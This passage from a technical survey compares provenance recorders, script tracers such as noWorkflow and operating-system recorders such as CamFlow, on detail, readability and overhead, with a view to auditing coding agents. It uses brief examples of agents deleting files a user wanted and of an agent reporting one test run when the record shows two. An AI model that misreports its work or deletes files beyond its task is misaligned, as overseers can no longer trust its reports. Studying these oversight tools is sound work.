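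A recorder inside the program can avoid the problem by identifying the file while it is open. CamFlow lets a program attach its own provenance to a particular version of a file if the program can supply the file descriptor, the number a process uses to refer to an open file. noWorkflow intercepts `open`, so in principle it could get this number. A script recorder and an operating-system recorder may still describe different kinds of things. StarFlow, for example, analyzes a program before running it and lists the files it should create, but PASS has no matching files until the program runs. Angelino and colleagues had to add a new type of link, called "stands-for", to connect each planned file to the real one.

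### In what sense a script trace is finer

A recorder can separate the inputs and outputs of a process without working at the level of the programming language. In *Towards Automated Collection of Application-Level Data Provenance*, Tariq, Ali and Gehani used a compiler to add recording code to programs, which requires recompiling them.

*Looking Inside the Black-Box* (Stamatogiannakis, Groth and Bos, 2014) describes DataTracker, which tracks data through compiled programs without modifying them. It marks each byte a program reads with the file and position it came from, then follows these marks through the machine instructions until the program writes the data out. In one test, a program searched four of Aesop's fables for lines with the word "lion". Only two contained it, and DataTracker linked the output to those two alone. An ordinary operating-system graph would have linked it to all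 four. In another test, a program converted several files to capital letters, and DataTracker linked each new file only to its own original.

Stamatogiannakis, Kazmi and colleagues (2016), in *Trade-offs in Automatic Provenance Capture*, compared three ways of recording a program:

| Method | Unit recorded | Coverage | False links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching system calls | File | The process and its children | Many |
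| Adding code with a compiler | Function | The process, without dynamic libraries | Depends on the settings |
| Following bytes through machine instructions | Byte | The process and its children | Negligible |

The byte-level record tracks smaller units of data than a script trace does, and it can also cover compiled libraries and programs such as gzip. But when Python runs a script, most of the machine instructions belong to the interpreter. A byte-level record might connect the characters in `total.txt` to the amounts in `orders.csv`, but it would not contain the name `total` or the number of the line that computed it. DataTracker also ignores data that affects a result only through a condition. In the earlier example with paid orders, it would miss the `status` column, which determined which amounts the script added.

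Within one process, a script trace shows more detail than an operating-system graph for code that the recorder can rewrite. For lines 2 to 9 of the orders script, the trace shows the sources of each of the two results separately, along with the intermediate values. The operating-system graph shows more detail for lines 10 and 11. It includes the files that gzip read, wrote and deleted, and the deletion of `orders.csv`, while the script trace includes only two function calls.

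## Are script traces easier to read?

The idea that script traces are easier to read combines the claim that their labels are more meaningful to people with the claim that people who use the traces find answers faster or make fewer mistakes.

The first claim follows from the design of the tools. In an operating-system graph, a node typically represents either a process, labeled with a number and a command, or a file, labeled with a path. In an RDataTracker graph, the node for an executed statement is labeled with a shortened copy of the statement and its line number, and the node for a value is labeled with the variable's name. In DDG Explorer, a reader can right-click a value's node to see the value, or a statement's node to see its lines highlighted in the script. These labels are only as informative as the names in the script, though, and a reader learns little more from a variable named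 `a` than from a process number.

Testing the second claim would require an experiment. Researchers could ask people the same questions about the same run, give some a script trace and others an operating-system graph, and compare their times and errors. The developers of script recorders mostly offer examples instead, and they acknowledge some doubts.

### How large the graphs get

In *Using Introspection to Collect Provenance in R*, Lerner, Boose and Perez count the nodes and edges in their graphs of a Harvard Forest script that processes weather station data. The script defines no functions and has 149 top-level statements and seven loops, one of which runs 2,880 times.

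| Detail level | Procedure nodes | Data nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (top-level statements only) | 149 | 168 | 557 |
| 1 (one iteration per loop) | 199 | 186 | 663 |
| 2 (up to ten iterations) | 564 | 367 | 1,653 |
| 3 (all iterations) | 18,270 | 6,306 | 25,928 |

Each label at level 3 may be clear by itself, but nobody will read 18,270 of them. The developers doubted, from their experience with users, that scientists would examine long graphs, even graphs of their own scripts. They therefore planned to work mainly on tools that use the record without showing it. One idea was a debugger that lists all the values a variable has had, or the places where its type changed.

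*Linking Prospective and Retrospective Provenance in Scripts* (Dey, Belhajjame and colleagues, 2015) takes a similar view of noWorkflow. It warns that the amount of recorded detail "can be overwhelming for users", who usually want to know where a few results came from and don't want to go through every statement. Its example is a short script that reads past temperatures and precipitation, chooses one of two weather models according to the average temperature, and plots the prediction. The noWorkflow graph of one run has 125 nodes, 85 of them labelled `row` or `return` because the script goes through its data row by row. The temperatures and the precipitation, which a reader would probably look for first, appear as `a` and `b`.

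### Collapsing and grouping

In DDG Explorer, a reader can collapse the part of a graph between a start node and its finish node. The call to `total_paid` in the earlier R example then becomes one node, which the reader can expand if the total looks wrong.

This works well if the author divided the script into functions, because the groups follow the structure of the code. The weather station script has no functions, so collapsing its loops still leaves 149 top-level statements, and the next larger group is the whole script as one node.

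With YesWorkflow, the author chooses the groups by adding comments to the script. For the paid orders in `summary.py`, they could look like this:

```python
# @begin add_up_paid_orders
# @in orders @as all_orders
# @out total @as paid_total
paid = [row for row in orders if row["status"] == "paid"]
total = sum(float(row["amount"]) for row in paid)
# @end add_up_paid_orders
```

The `@begin` and `@end` comments mark a block of code as one step. The `@in` and `@out` comments name the step's input and output data, and `@as` gives a variable a more descriptive name. YesWorkflow connects two steps when an output of one has the same name as an input of the other. It can draw the result with steps, data or both as nodes. Because the notation is written in comments, it works in Python, R and MATLAB. *YesWorkflow* reports that the scientists who tried it on their own scripts needed a few hours to learn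 the notation and add the comments.

The drawing shows what the author wrote about the script, which may differ from what the script does. YesWorkflow reads only the comments, and a module to check them against the code was still a plan in 2015. Dey and colleagues therefore combined the comments with a noWorkflow trace. Their program works in four steps:

1. It finds the variables that the comments mention.
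2. It follows the recorded links to find everything that each of these depends on, directly or through other values.
3. It keeps only the links between items that the comments mention.
4. It removes a link between two items if a path through a third already connects them.

This reduces the graph of the weather script from 125 nodes to 14. A reader can follow `output.png` back through the plot, the two extracted columns and the model to `data1.dat` and `data2.dat`. The comments allow for either weather model, and the trace shows that `model2` ran.

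The program first had to repair the trace, because noWorkflow did not always connect a function's returned value to the right variable and could miss changes to an object, such as an item added with `list.append`. These faults were in an early version of noWorkflow, but they matter for any summary of this kind because a missing link is hard to notice in the full graph and even harder to notice in the 14-node version.

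A trace can also rule out dependencies that the comments suggest. *Revealing the Detailed Lineage of Script Outputs Using Hybrid Provenance*, by Zhang, Cao and colleagues, uses a script that processes signals from the two LIGO gravitational-wave detectors, in Hanford and Livingston. One block of code filters both signals, so the comments list both as inputs. Going by the comments alone, the filtered Livingston signal could depend on either detector, but the noWorkflow trace links it only to the Livingston data. The n-by-m problem can therefore also occur within a block that a person marked out by hand.

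Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that combining comments with a trace doesn't work when a result depends on several executions of the same earlier block, as can easily happen in a loop. For a different script, which cleans biodiversity records, they used log files instead of a trace. The script writes a line whenever it changes or rejects a record, and a comment in the script describes the line's format. YesWorkflow can then list which records changed and why, and a person can still read the log directly. However, someone has to write the logging code, and the log contains only the events that person thought to include.

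### Asking a question instead of reading the graph

Often a reader has a specific question, such as which files a result came from, and doesn't need to see a graph at all. noWorkflow can export its record as facts for Prolog, a language for logical queries. Dey and colleagues give this example:

```prolog
dependency(6, 34, 94, 93).
```

This means that in trial 6, value 94 depends on value 93, as recorded in link 34. A query can chain such facts with a recursive rule. Under this rule, value A derives from value B if A links directly to B or to another value that derives from B. Applied to `summary.py`, the rule would trace `total.txt` back to `orders.csv`. noWorkflow has a built-in rule, `access_influence`, for finding files that may have influenced another file.

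Dey and colleagues also use the names from YesWorkflow's comments in their queries. Someone who has never seen the weather script can ask for the "temperatureDataFile" and get `data1.dat`. This answer is much shorter than the graph, but the reader has to know the query language and what to ask. A query for the sources of `total.txt` would not return a deleted file that nobody had thought to ask about.

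Comparing two trials helps a reader who doesn't know what to ask. noWorkflow's `diff` command compares trials that noWorkflow has stored. A comparison can reveal changes in input files, module versions or environment variables.

The same approach would help with the capital letter in "Paid". Suppose the agent runs `summary.py` once with the mistake and once without it. The values for lines 2 and 3 match, and the first difference is on line 4, where `paid` has zero rows in one run and three in the other, so the reader can start there. Larger edits make this harder because lines move and variables get new names, so a program has to work out which values in the two runs correspond. If an agent runs a script only once, there is nothing to compare it with.

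The encapsulator tool returns a shorter script instead of a graph. It uses a trace of an R script to find the code behind a chosen table or figure. Pasquier and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. The tool deletes the edges that show only the order of execution, leaving those that show the use and creation of data.
2. It starts at the chosen output and follows these edges back to every statement and input that contributed to it.
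3. It keeps those statements in their original order, adds the libraries they need and tidies the formatting.
4. It runs the shortened script and checks that the output is identical to the original.

In the example, a fictional scientist has a messy script of about 60 lines, full of abandoned attempts, and a reviewer gets about a dozen clean lines for each figure. This is a scenario, not a measurement, but the approach has two advantages. Anyone who knows R can read the result, and the last step tests whether the tool left out anything necessary.

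Shortening a script to the code behind one output may remove lines that are important to someone checking on an agent. In the orders script from the previous section, the code behind `total.txt` is lines 2, 4, 6 and 7 and the import of `csv`. Line 11 deletes `orders.csv`, but this doesn't affect the total, so a reader of the shortened script would not see the deletion.

None of this work measures how well people read the results. Dey and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Pasquier and colleagues rely on examples. Neither they nor Lerner, Boose and Perez report a test comparing people who used script traces with people who used operating-system graphs. Wong and Chen did not measure whether their ExecWeave graphs help people debug. It is reasonable to say that script traces have more meaningful labels, but we don't know how much time they save people.

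### Language models as readers

A language model can read a long record quickly, and researchers have measured how much runtime information helps models with certain tasks.

*TraceCoder* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses traces to repair faulty code written by a language model. When a program fails its tests, one agent inserts print statements at places that seem relevant to the failure. After the tests run again, a second agent reads the printed trace and notes on earlier failed repairs, and works out the cause. A third agent then changes the code. The system makes up to five attempts and can return to the best earlier version if a repair makes things worse.

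In one example, a function should return only positive numbers, but for the input 0, 1 and −1 it returns 0 and 1. The failed test shows only that the result is wrong. The trace also shows that the function evaluated `0 >= 0` as true and kept the 0. Replacing `>=` with `>` fixes the error.

Huang and colleagues measured the contribution of the traces with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, on a set of realistic Python tasks called BigCodeBench-Complete:

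| Version | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full system | 89.04% |
| Without runtime traces | 78.51% |
| Without traces or the analysis agent | 75.09% |
| No repair | 53.77% |

The traces therefore added about 10.5 percentage points, on top of the almost 25 added by repeated attempts without them. On ClassEval, a harder set of tasks in which the model writes whole classes, the system averaged about 46,000 tokens (word pieces) per task, compared with 2,900 for a single attempt.

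When Huang and colleagues added the print statements to 382 programs that already passed their tests, only one program then failed. But these traces are very different from noWorkflow's. The model decides what to print and already knows which test failed, so the result is short and focuses on the likely problem. The experiment supports giving a model values from inside a run, but it doesn't show whether a model would do as well with a complete trace, in which the relevant line might be one of thousands.

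*CRANE-LLM* (Wang, Hernández López and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the current state of a notebook helps a model predict crashes. Before a cell runs, the tool summarizes the variables that the cell mentions. For a table, the summary includes the type and range of values in each column, up to 20 columns by default. For an array, it includes the shape and element type. The model receives this summary with the code of the cell and of the cells that have already run, and predicts whether the cell will crash and why.

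The test used 111 machine-learning notebooks that crash and the repaired version of each. The table shows the percentage of notebooks that the models judged correctly. For the first pair of columns, a model also had to give the right reason for a crash.

| Model | Prediction and reason, code only | Prediction and reason, with state | Prediction, code only | Prediction, with state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
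| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 58.1% | 65.3% | 67.6% | 73.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 63.1% | 72.5% | 69.8% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5 | 68.9% | 76.6% | 76.1% | 80.6% |

All three improvements were statistically significant when the models had to explain the crash, but only Qwen's was significant when they just had to predict it. In one notebook, a machine-learning model trained on 58 columns was about to receive a table with 53. Both tables came from files, so the mismatch wasn't visible in the code, and GPT-5 predicted the crash only when it had the summary.

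When Wang and colleagues added documentation for the functions in the cell, the input grew by 73.6 percent on average, but none of the models predicted crashes better. This is a reason to be cautious about giving a model an entire script trace. CRANE-LLM's summaries don't record how values were derived, so its results are evidence for the "Value" column of the simplified traces in earlier sections but don't test the "Derived from" column.

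A model can also help a person query a record that the model itself doesn't read. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent that turns questions in plain English into pandas code, which the software runs on a table of recorded tasks. A task is usually a function that the programmer has marked for recording. The model receives the names and types of the fields, a few example values and some guidelines, so the length of its input doesn't depend on the number of tasks in the table. Users can see the generated code in the interface and correct it.

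Souza and colleagues wrote 20 test questions with reference answers and had GPT and Claude, which were also among the tested models, grade the agent's code from 0 to 1. When GPT graded, GPT-4 scored 0.06 with only basic instructions and 0.97 with examples, field descriptions and guidelines. Claude graded a little more strictly and gave GPT-4 0.91. The guidelines improved scores the most relative to their length. The researchers had refined them by hand on the same small workflow until the results were satisfactory, so the final scores may be somewhat inflated.

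A live demonstration on a chemistry workflow was a harder test, because the agent received no special preparation for it. The researchers judged eight of its ten answers to be at least partly correct. One of the two wrong answers was to a simple question about how many atoms were in the original ethanol molecule. The agent also counted the atoms in all the fragments and answered 81 instead of 9.

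Three limitations of the agent matter particularly for script traces. The models made more mistakes on questions about how data moved between tasks and the order in which tasks ran than on questions about timing or hardware. Souza and colleagues also left to future work questions that require following a long chain of links, because a pandas table isn't well suited to them. Finding where a result came from usually requires following such a chain. Finally, the agent relies on programmers to name variables and functions meaningfully, so unclear names cause problems for models as well as people.

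All three experiments test debugging or querying. In TraceCoder, the model starts from a failed test, and in CRANE-LLM, it is told to look for a crash. Someone who audits an agent's actions may have no such signal. A script can pass its tests and still delete a file that the user wanted to keep, and none of these experiments measured whether a model with a trace would detect that.

### From a finding back to the data

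*LEDGER* comes closer to an audit. Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) present it as a way to trace what an agent reported back to the evidence. It runs beside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and records a session's messages, commands and results. A language model then groups these records into steps and phases and adds labelled links such as "uses", "produces", "checked by" and "supports".

In one case study, the agent had to clean hourly air-quality measurements and describe how pollution changes over a typical day. A reviewer who wants to check the reported pattern can follow the links backward:

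1. The agent's final statement leads to its report, a table of hourly averages and a plot.
2. These lead to the run of the script that created them.
3. The run leads to the script's history, including a first attempt that failed because an optional library was missing, and the patch that fixed it.
4. The earlier steps show how the agent inspected the source file before it decided how to clean the data.

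A table of missing values appears next to the results, so the reviewer can also check whether the averages are based on enough data. In the second case study, the agent added a function to an existing code library and ended by reporting one successful test run. The graph shows that there were two, and which behavior each one checked.

Kim and colleagues did not test LEDGER with reviewers, so it is not known whether people find errors faster with it. A model infers the groups and links, which can be "incomplete, unstable, or wrong". The interface therefore keeps the original records available, and its developers describe the graph as an aid to review, not a source of truth.

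LEDGER also finds files by reading the text of commands and their output, so it has no record of what happened inside the script. The script appears as a single step in the path from the plot to the measurements. If the script had dropped the wrong rows before calculating the averages, the path might look the same. Kim and colleagues suggest adding tools that record how tables and columns depend on one another, and a script trace could supply part of that record.

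## What does the recording cost in time and storage?

A recorder slows a run and uses storage because it does some work at every event it captures and saves the result. A script recorder captures statements, calls or values, and most of its overhead comes from loops. An operating-system recorder captures system calls, and most of its overhead comes from file and network use and from starting programs.

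The following constructed script adds up a million amounts from one file:

```python
total = 0.0
for line in open("amounts.txt"):
    total += float(line)
```

If each of the million lines is 8 bytes, the file is 8 MB. Python reads such a file in blocks, often of 8 KB, so an operating-system recorder records about 1,000 reads, plus the calls that open and close the file. A recorder that works statement by statement records a million additions. For each addition, noWorkflow 2 would record at least three values: `line`, `float(line)` and the new `total`.

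The table shows the overhead if every record took 10 microseconds and 100 bytes. These figures are invented and are the same for all three recorders, so that the overhead differs only with the number of records.

| Recorder | Records | Added time | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | About 1,000 | 0.01 s | 0.1 MB |
| Statement by statement | 1,000,000 | 10 s | 100 MB |
| Value by value | 3,000,000 | 30 s | 300 MB |

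Without a recorder, the loop would take well under a second on an ordinary laptop.

Other scripts execute far fewer statements than system calls. For example, one call to R's `file.copy` can copy 100,000 small files. A script trace records that call as one statement, but it makes at least 600,000 system calls, because each copy has to open two files, read from one, write to the other and close both.

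If an agent added up the amounts with one pandas call instead of a loop, the script trace would shrink from a million records to a few, but the number of file reads would stay roughly the same.

### RDataTracker on two R scripts

*Using Introspection to Collect Provenance in R* reports a speed test on two scripts from Harvard Forest. The Met script is the weather station script mentioned earlier, and the Hydro script processes data from six water-monitoring stations. Both scripts produce tables and graphs for a website.

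| | Met | Hydro |
|---|---|---|
| Input files | 2 | 6 |
| Data values | 27,320 | 82,294 |
| Output files | 6 | 3 |
| Top-level statements | 149 | 141 |
| Functions defined | 0 | 3 |
| Loops | 7 | 8 |

Lerner, Boose and Perez ran the scripts on saved input files so network speed could not affect the results. They averaged five runs for each setting. They varied the detail level from 0 (top-level statements only) to 3 (every iteration of every loop) and tried four snapshot settings: no snapshots, snapshots of up to 10 KB each, snapshots of up to 100 KB each, and snapshots of any size.

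More detail and larger snapshots both made the scripts slower. At level 3, even without snapshots, Met took 678 seconds and Hydro had not finished after several hours. The developers called this slowdown unacceptable. Level 3 was so slow because both scripts loop through tables row by row, and Hydro also calls its own functions as it does so. The developers published the other running times only as a chart.

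The level 3 graph for Met has 18,270 procedure nodes, so the 678 seconds average about 37 milliseconds per node, including the script's own work. That is thousands of times more than the 10 microseconds assumed above. At this rate, a loop with a million steps would take more than ten hours. This projection is rough because the time per node may change as the graph grows.

Hydro's graph grew as follows:

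| Detail level | Procedure nodes | Data nodes | Edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 141 | 162 | 493 |
| 1 | 296 | 224 | 913 |
| 2 | 1,282 | 738 | 4,045 |

Hydro has slightly fewer procedure nodes than Met at level 0, but more than twice as many at level 2 with up to ten iterations per loop.

Snapshots of up to 10 KB made little difference to running time or disk space. Larger snapshots can take up a lot of space when a script keeps changing a big table, because the tool saves a new copy after each change. Without a size limit, a script that changes a 50 MB table 100 times could produce about 5 GB of snapshots.

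The developers warn against drawing broad conclusions from two scripts, but the pattern is still useful because it follows from how the tool works. At level 0, the number of executed statements in the graph depends on the length of the script, not the number of rows in its data. A short script should therefore produce a small graph even if its tables are large, although copying the input and output files still takes time.

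### noWorkflow's file copies

The published tests of noWorkflow's overhead mostly concern the space its copies of files take up. Pimentel includes a 2018 evaluation by Vynicius Pontes, then an undergraduate, who compared noWorkflow 1's original content store with the one based on Git. Unlike the original store, Git compresses files and can store a new version as differences from another one.

Pontes ran seven scripts four times with each store. noWorkflow can use Git through one of two libraries, PyGit2, which relies on C code, or Dulwich, which is written entirely in Python.

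| Store | Total size | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 894 MB | 1,111 s |
| Git with PyGit2 | 311 MB (65% smaller) | 1,132 s (1.9% longer) |
| Git with Dulwich | 283 MB (68% smaller) | 1,592 s (43% longer) |

PyGit2 is clearly the better choice for speed, though it is harder to install.

In a second test, a script added about 13 MB of random text to the same file in each of ten trials. The file grew to roughly 130 MB, but the original store reached 721 MB because it kept a full copy of each version. With PyGit2, the store took up 557 MB, and noWorkflow's cleanup command, `now gc`, reduced this to 189 MB by storing differences between versions.

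These results may not apply to very large files. Git was designed for source code, and most of the test files were no larger than a few megabytes.

Pontes compared the stores only with each other and did not run the scripts without noWorkflow, so the times don't show how much the recorder slowed the scripts down. No published figure appears to exist for how much noWorkflow 2 slows a script. The slowdown is probably large in loops, because the tool runs extra code for nearly every expression. ipyflow's developers gave a slowdown of 100 times or more for tracing every bytecode instruction, which may be a rough guide.

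### Python's tracing hooks

Recorders that don't rewrite a script can use hooks, which make the Python interpreter call one of the recorder's functions at certain events. noWorkflow 0 used `sys.setprofile`, which covers function calls and returns. The finer mode of noWorkflow 1 used `sys.settrace`, which also covers lines.

In the loop at the start of this section, `sys.settrace` would run the tool's function about two million times, because each step executes two lines. These calls take time even if the function does nothing. Profilers and debuggers commonly slow programs by an order of magnitude, according to *PEP 669*, a formal proposal for changing Python (Shannon, 2021).

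The proposal led to a new interface, `sys.monitoring`, which became part of Python 3.12 in 2023. A tool selects the events to receive and can limit them to certain functions. The internals guide *sys.monitoring* explains that Python then replaces the relevant bytecode instructions with versions that report the event. Code without such events runs at almost its normal speed. A tool can also turn off an event at one place in the code, for example after the first pass through a loop.

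According to JetBrains' *New Low-Impact Monitoring API in Python 3.12* (2024), the new interface can make debugging up to 20 times faster than the old one. JetBrains had previously turned off two debugging features by default in PyCharm, its program for writing Python. One of them stops a program whenever an error occurs.

A debugger benefits greatly because it usually needs to stop at only a few places. A provenance recorder that records every line would still have to handle two million events in the loop above. In the public discussion of *PEP 669*, the developer of a profiling library similarly suspected that monitoring every function call, then checking whether each one mattered, could still be slow.

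The new interface also doesn't show which values a line used. noWorkflow 2 doesn't use the hooks to record execution, so `sys.monitoring` wouldn't make it faster. Older recorders still work because *Implementation of PEP 669* (Shannon, 2023) connected the old hooks to the new machinery. But for the recorders to benefit fully, their developers would have to rewrite them to request fewer events.

### Operating-system recorders outside the kernel

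Some operating-system recorders run as ordinary programs and don't need changes to the kernel. Grayson, Aguilar and colleagues (2024), in *A benchmark suite and performance analysis of user-space provenance collectors*, identified 45 provenance tools and related programs and compared the five that they could run on all their tests:

- fsatrace logs file activity. It puts its own versions of standard library functions in front of the real ones, so the program's calls pass through it.
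- strace logs system calls. It uses ptrace, a Linux facility that lets one program pause and inspect another.
- CARE and ReproZip also use ptrace, and save copies of the files a program needs so that someone can run it again elsewhere.
- RR, which uses ptrace too, saves the response to each system call so that a debugger can replay the run exactly.

The researchers ran every combination three times on one processor core. The table shows the average percentage increase in running time for some of the workloads.

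| Workload | fsatrace | CARE | strace | RR | ReproZip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data science in notebooks | 4 | 15 | 32 | 20 | 174 |
| Data science in Python | 5 | 85 | 84 | 150 | 346 |
| Heavy calculation (SPLASH-3) | 5 | 9 | 16 | 49 | 75 |
| Copying files (`cp`) | 37 | 641 | 380 | 232 | 5,791 |
| All workloads | 0 | 45 | 66 | 146 | 193 |

As expected, recording added much more overhead to copying files than to calculation. The Python tests import modules, which involves opening many small files, and this may be why those tests slowed more than the notebooks. The slowdown from imports matters for short scripts, which can spend much of their time on them.

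Grayson and colleagues concluded that every tool except fsatrace was too slow to leave on permanently. But fsatrace doesn't record when one program starts another, so for the orders script in the earlier comparison, it wouldn't show that Python had started gzip.

In their 2016 comparison, Stamatogiannakis and colleagues also measured the speed of the three methods: watching system calls (with strace), adding code with a compiler (LLVMTrace) and following bytes (DataTracker). They used UnixBench, which tests basic operations such as copying files and creating processes. The table shows how many times as long an operation took with each method.

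| Operation | strace | LLVMTrace | DataTracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a file with a 4,096-byte buffer | 17.5 | 0.93 | 80.3 |
| Making a minimal system call | 136 | 1.64 | 63.6 |
| Creating a process | 2.33 | 5,376 | 617 |
| Processing a file with a shell script | 3.13 | 1.67 | 1,468 |

LLVMTrace records smaller units than strace but was faster on nine of the ten tests. UnixBench makes system calls constantly, and strace has to pause the program twice for each one. A program that makes many function calls and few system calls could produce the opposite result. LLVMTrace's value of 0.93 doesn't mean that recording speeds up a program, because the researchers compiled the LLVMTrace version with a different compiler, which may account for the small gain.

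### Recorders in the kernel

Recorders in the kernel avoid pausing a program for every system call. In *Are we there yet?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2023) tested three of them: Sysdig, LTTng and Auditd, which uses the Linux audit system. On average, the recorders slowed an application built with Django, a Python framework for websites, by only 0.8 to 1.6 percent. The web server Nginx slowed down much more. With Auditd, it took up to 821 percent longer to handle a request on a virtual machine with one processor core, which the recorder and the server had to share. On a virtual machine with 32 cores, the increase was 10.9 percent.

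Dong and colleagues had the recorders write their data to memory instead of a disk, so the overhead would probably be higher in normal use. They found that security engineers wanted overhead below 3 percent. All three recorders met that target for the Django application, but none did for Nginx on average.

These averages don't show whether a recorder kept everything it was supposed to. Houssel, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Kernel Telemetry Options for Security-Oriented Provenance*, measured both overhead and lost records for five open-source systems. They used three heavy workloads:

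- a web server that handled 50,000 connections
- Postmark, a file benchmark that wrote 50,000 files of 512 KB each
- a loop that started the small program `echo` 50,000 times

Each workload should produce a known number of events, so subtracting the recorded events gives the number missing. If a recorder captured only 5,000 of 50,000 process creations, for example, it lost 90 percent.

| System | Added processor time | Lost records |
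|---|---|---|
| CamFlow | 45% for files, 55% for the network | 95–96% in two workloads, none for processes |
| SPADE | 13.4% for processes | 91–99% |
| eAudit | 12% for files, 5.9% for the network | None |

The other two systems, ProvBPF and ConProv, also lost most of their records in most workloads. eAudit was the only one that lost nothing, but it saves a raw stream of system calls and doesn't build a graph. Its stream for the process workload corresponds to 4.1 million edges.

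A recorder that drops most events has less to process and store, so its measured overhead can be misleadingly low. For someone checking an agent's work, a lost record could be the one showing that the agent deleted an important file. Most agents' scripts probably put much less strain on a recorder than these workloads do, but Houssel and colleagues did not measure how many records the systems lose under a light load.

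CamFlow's developers reported much lower overhead in 2017. Recording the whole system added 2 percent to the time needed to compile the Linux kernel and 11 percent to Postmark. The Apache web server handled 12 percent fewer requests per second, and one operation of the Redis database had the largest reduction, at 22 percent. A standard set of Python tests took less than 1 percent longer. These tests did not measure lost records.

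Small operations can slow down more than whole programs. In the 2017 tests, CamFlow doubled the time taken by the system call that looks up a file's details, from 0.39 to 0.78 microseconds. A script would have to make more than two million such calls to take an extra second.

### ExecWeave

ExecWeave combines an agent's own log with observations of processes, files and network connections. Its portable collector takes snapshots of processes and connections at regular intervals and receives notifications when files change, but doesn't intercept system calls.

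Wong and Chen measured the collector's overhead on Linux with three workloads that repeatedly write, read and hash files and start other processes. Each run with the collector did the same work as a run without it.

| Workload | File steps | Time without collector | Time with collector | Median increase | Data stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | 64 | 0.09 s | 0.47 s | 408.8% | 1 MB |
| Medium | 4,000 | 1.29 s | 2.39 s | 85.2% | 6 MB |
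| Long | 20,000 | 4.12 s | 6.69 s | 62.3% | 13 MB |

The measured times include starting and stopping the collector, which makes a big difference to a run that otherwise takes a tenth of a second. The 409 percent increase amounts to less than 0.4 seconds, which is unlikely to bother someone waiting for an agent to write a script but would add up over thousands of short commands. The long workload is a better measure of how much continuous recording slows a script. The collector added about 2.6 seconds to that run of about four seconds.

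### Why the figures don't give a ranking

These percentages are not a reliable way to rank the recorders, because results can differ widely even for the same recorder and benchmark program. CamFlow added 11 percent to Postmark's elapsed time in 2017 and 45 percent to its processor time in 2026. Processor time leaves out time spent waiting, for example for a disk. The two tests also used different file sizes, computers and versions of CamFlow.

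Studies also differ in how they treat startup time. Wong and Chen included it in their measurements, whereas Grayson and colleagues ran very short programs in a loop to reduce its effect. A recorder that takes half a second to start would do poorly in the first test but might do well in the second.

The recorders also differ in what they record. fsatrace logs file activity, ReproZip also copies files, and RDataTracker can save every value a variable has had. None of these studies ran the same Python or R script with both a script recorder and an operating-system recorder.

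It is safer to estimate overhead from what a particular script does. If the script loads a file and then calculates for a long time, a recorder in the operating-system kernel should add little overhead, as the Django and Python results suggest, but a detailed script trace could make the script many times slower. If the script consists of a few statements that handle thousands of files, a statement-level trace may add less overhead than the kernel recorder, provided that the tracer doesn't copy all the files.

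### Ways to reduce the overhead

The simplest way to reduce the time and storage a script trace takes is to record fewer statements, for example by choosing a lower detail level in RDataTracker. At level 0, the trace records nothing inside the loops. At level 2, it records ten iterations per loop, which is enough to check a formula but not to find a single bad value in row 500.

A user could record little at first, then rerun the script with more detailed recording if something looks wrong. Lerner, Boose and Perez point out that this may not work for a script that uses random numbers, for example, because the second run can give a different result. Rerunning also requires the original input files, which the first run may have changed or deleted.

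To save space, a recorder can limit the size of its snapshots, but then it can't restore a large table from them. RDataTracker's developers suggest instead saving a table only when a large part of it changes. After smaller changes, the tool could recalculate the table when someone needs it by rerunning the recorded statements. This takes extra time and works only if those statements always give the same result.

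Copying files also takes time. Grayson and colleagues suggest that a recorder could wait before copying a file that a program has only read. The file stays available until something changes it, so the recorder could copy it just before the first change or after the run. The program would spend less time waiting, but the recorder would have to catch every change in time, including changes by other programs.

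An operating-system recorder can ignore programs that the user isn't interested in, and it saves most by doing so early. Houssel and colleagues ran the same work in two containers, which are isolated environments that share one kernel, and wanted records from only one of them. They compared three ways of filtering with a small eBPF program that recorded new processes:

| When the filter applies | Added processor time |
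|---|---|
| Before the program runs | 0.45% |
| While the program runs | 0.85% |
| After it has saved all events | 1.66% |

The last method also stored twice as many records. The first method would suit an agent that works in its own container well, but the record would leave out anything that happens outside the container, such as the work of a database server that the agent's script contacts.

CamFlow offers similar filters. In 2017, recording only selected activity reduced its overhead on the Postmark benchmark from 11 to 6 percent. Leaving out directories and permission checks reduced the data recorded for a simple download by 20 percent. The developers stress that a filtered record is incomplete, so users need to know in advance which information they won't need.

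A collector that takes snapshots, like ExecWeave's, could take them less often. Wong and Chen tested how this affects coverage by starting short-lived processes and checking whether the collector detected them. With a snapshot every 20 milliseconds, it detected a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs. With one every half second, it detected that process in none of the runs, and it missed a process lasting about a quarter of a second in 17 of 30. A script can easily start a program that deletes a file and exits within a quarter of a second. The collector might still receive a notification that the file had disappeared, but the notification doesn't identify the process responsible.

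## What changes when the script's author is an agent?

Searches of research papers and the web found no published test of noWorkflow, RDataTracker or a similar recorder on scripts written by agents. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026), who build records for agents, cite noWorkflow in *K-Dense BYOK* as evidence that a tool can capture a program's software environment by watching it run, but their own system doesn't look inside scripts. In the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust*, Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and listed the levels of detail at which those works record an agent's run. The levels range from the whole run down to single parameters of a tool call and single claims or spans of text, but they don't include statements or variables inside a script.

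Any judgment about how well script recorders suit agents is therefore based on how the tools work and what agents do, not on a direct test.

### Several languages in one task

An agent might unpack an archive with a shell command, clean the data in Python and fit a model in R. The terminal agents in *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* install packages and edit files as well as run scripts. Editing doesn't always go through the shell. According to *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Claude Code and OpenCode have separate tools for reading, writing and editing files, while SWE-Agent works mainly through the shell.

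noWorkflow could record the Python step and rdtLite the R step, but neither would record the unpacking, and a reader would have to connect the two records through the files they share. A recorder that works at the level of shell commands covers all three steps in one format.

Kirchner, Riege and Hoffmann (2024), in *Bashing irreproducibility with shournal*, present such a recorder for Linux. Its name is short for "shell journal", and it links each command to the files that the command used:

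1. shournal marks the process that runs the command. Any process that a marked process starts is marked too, so the record covers other programs that a script calls.
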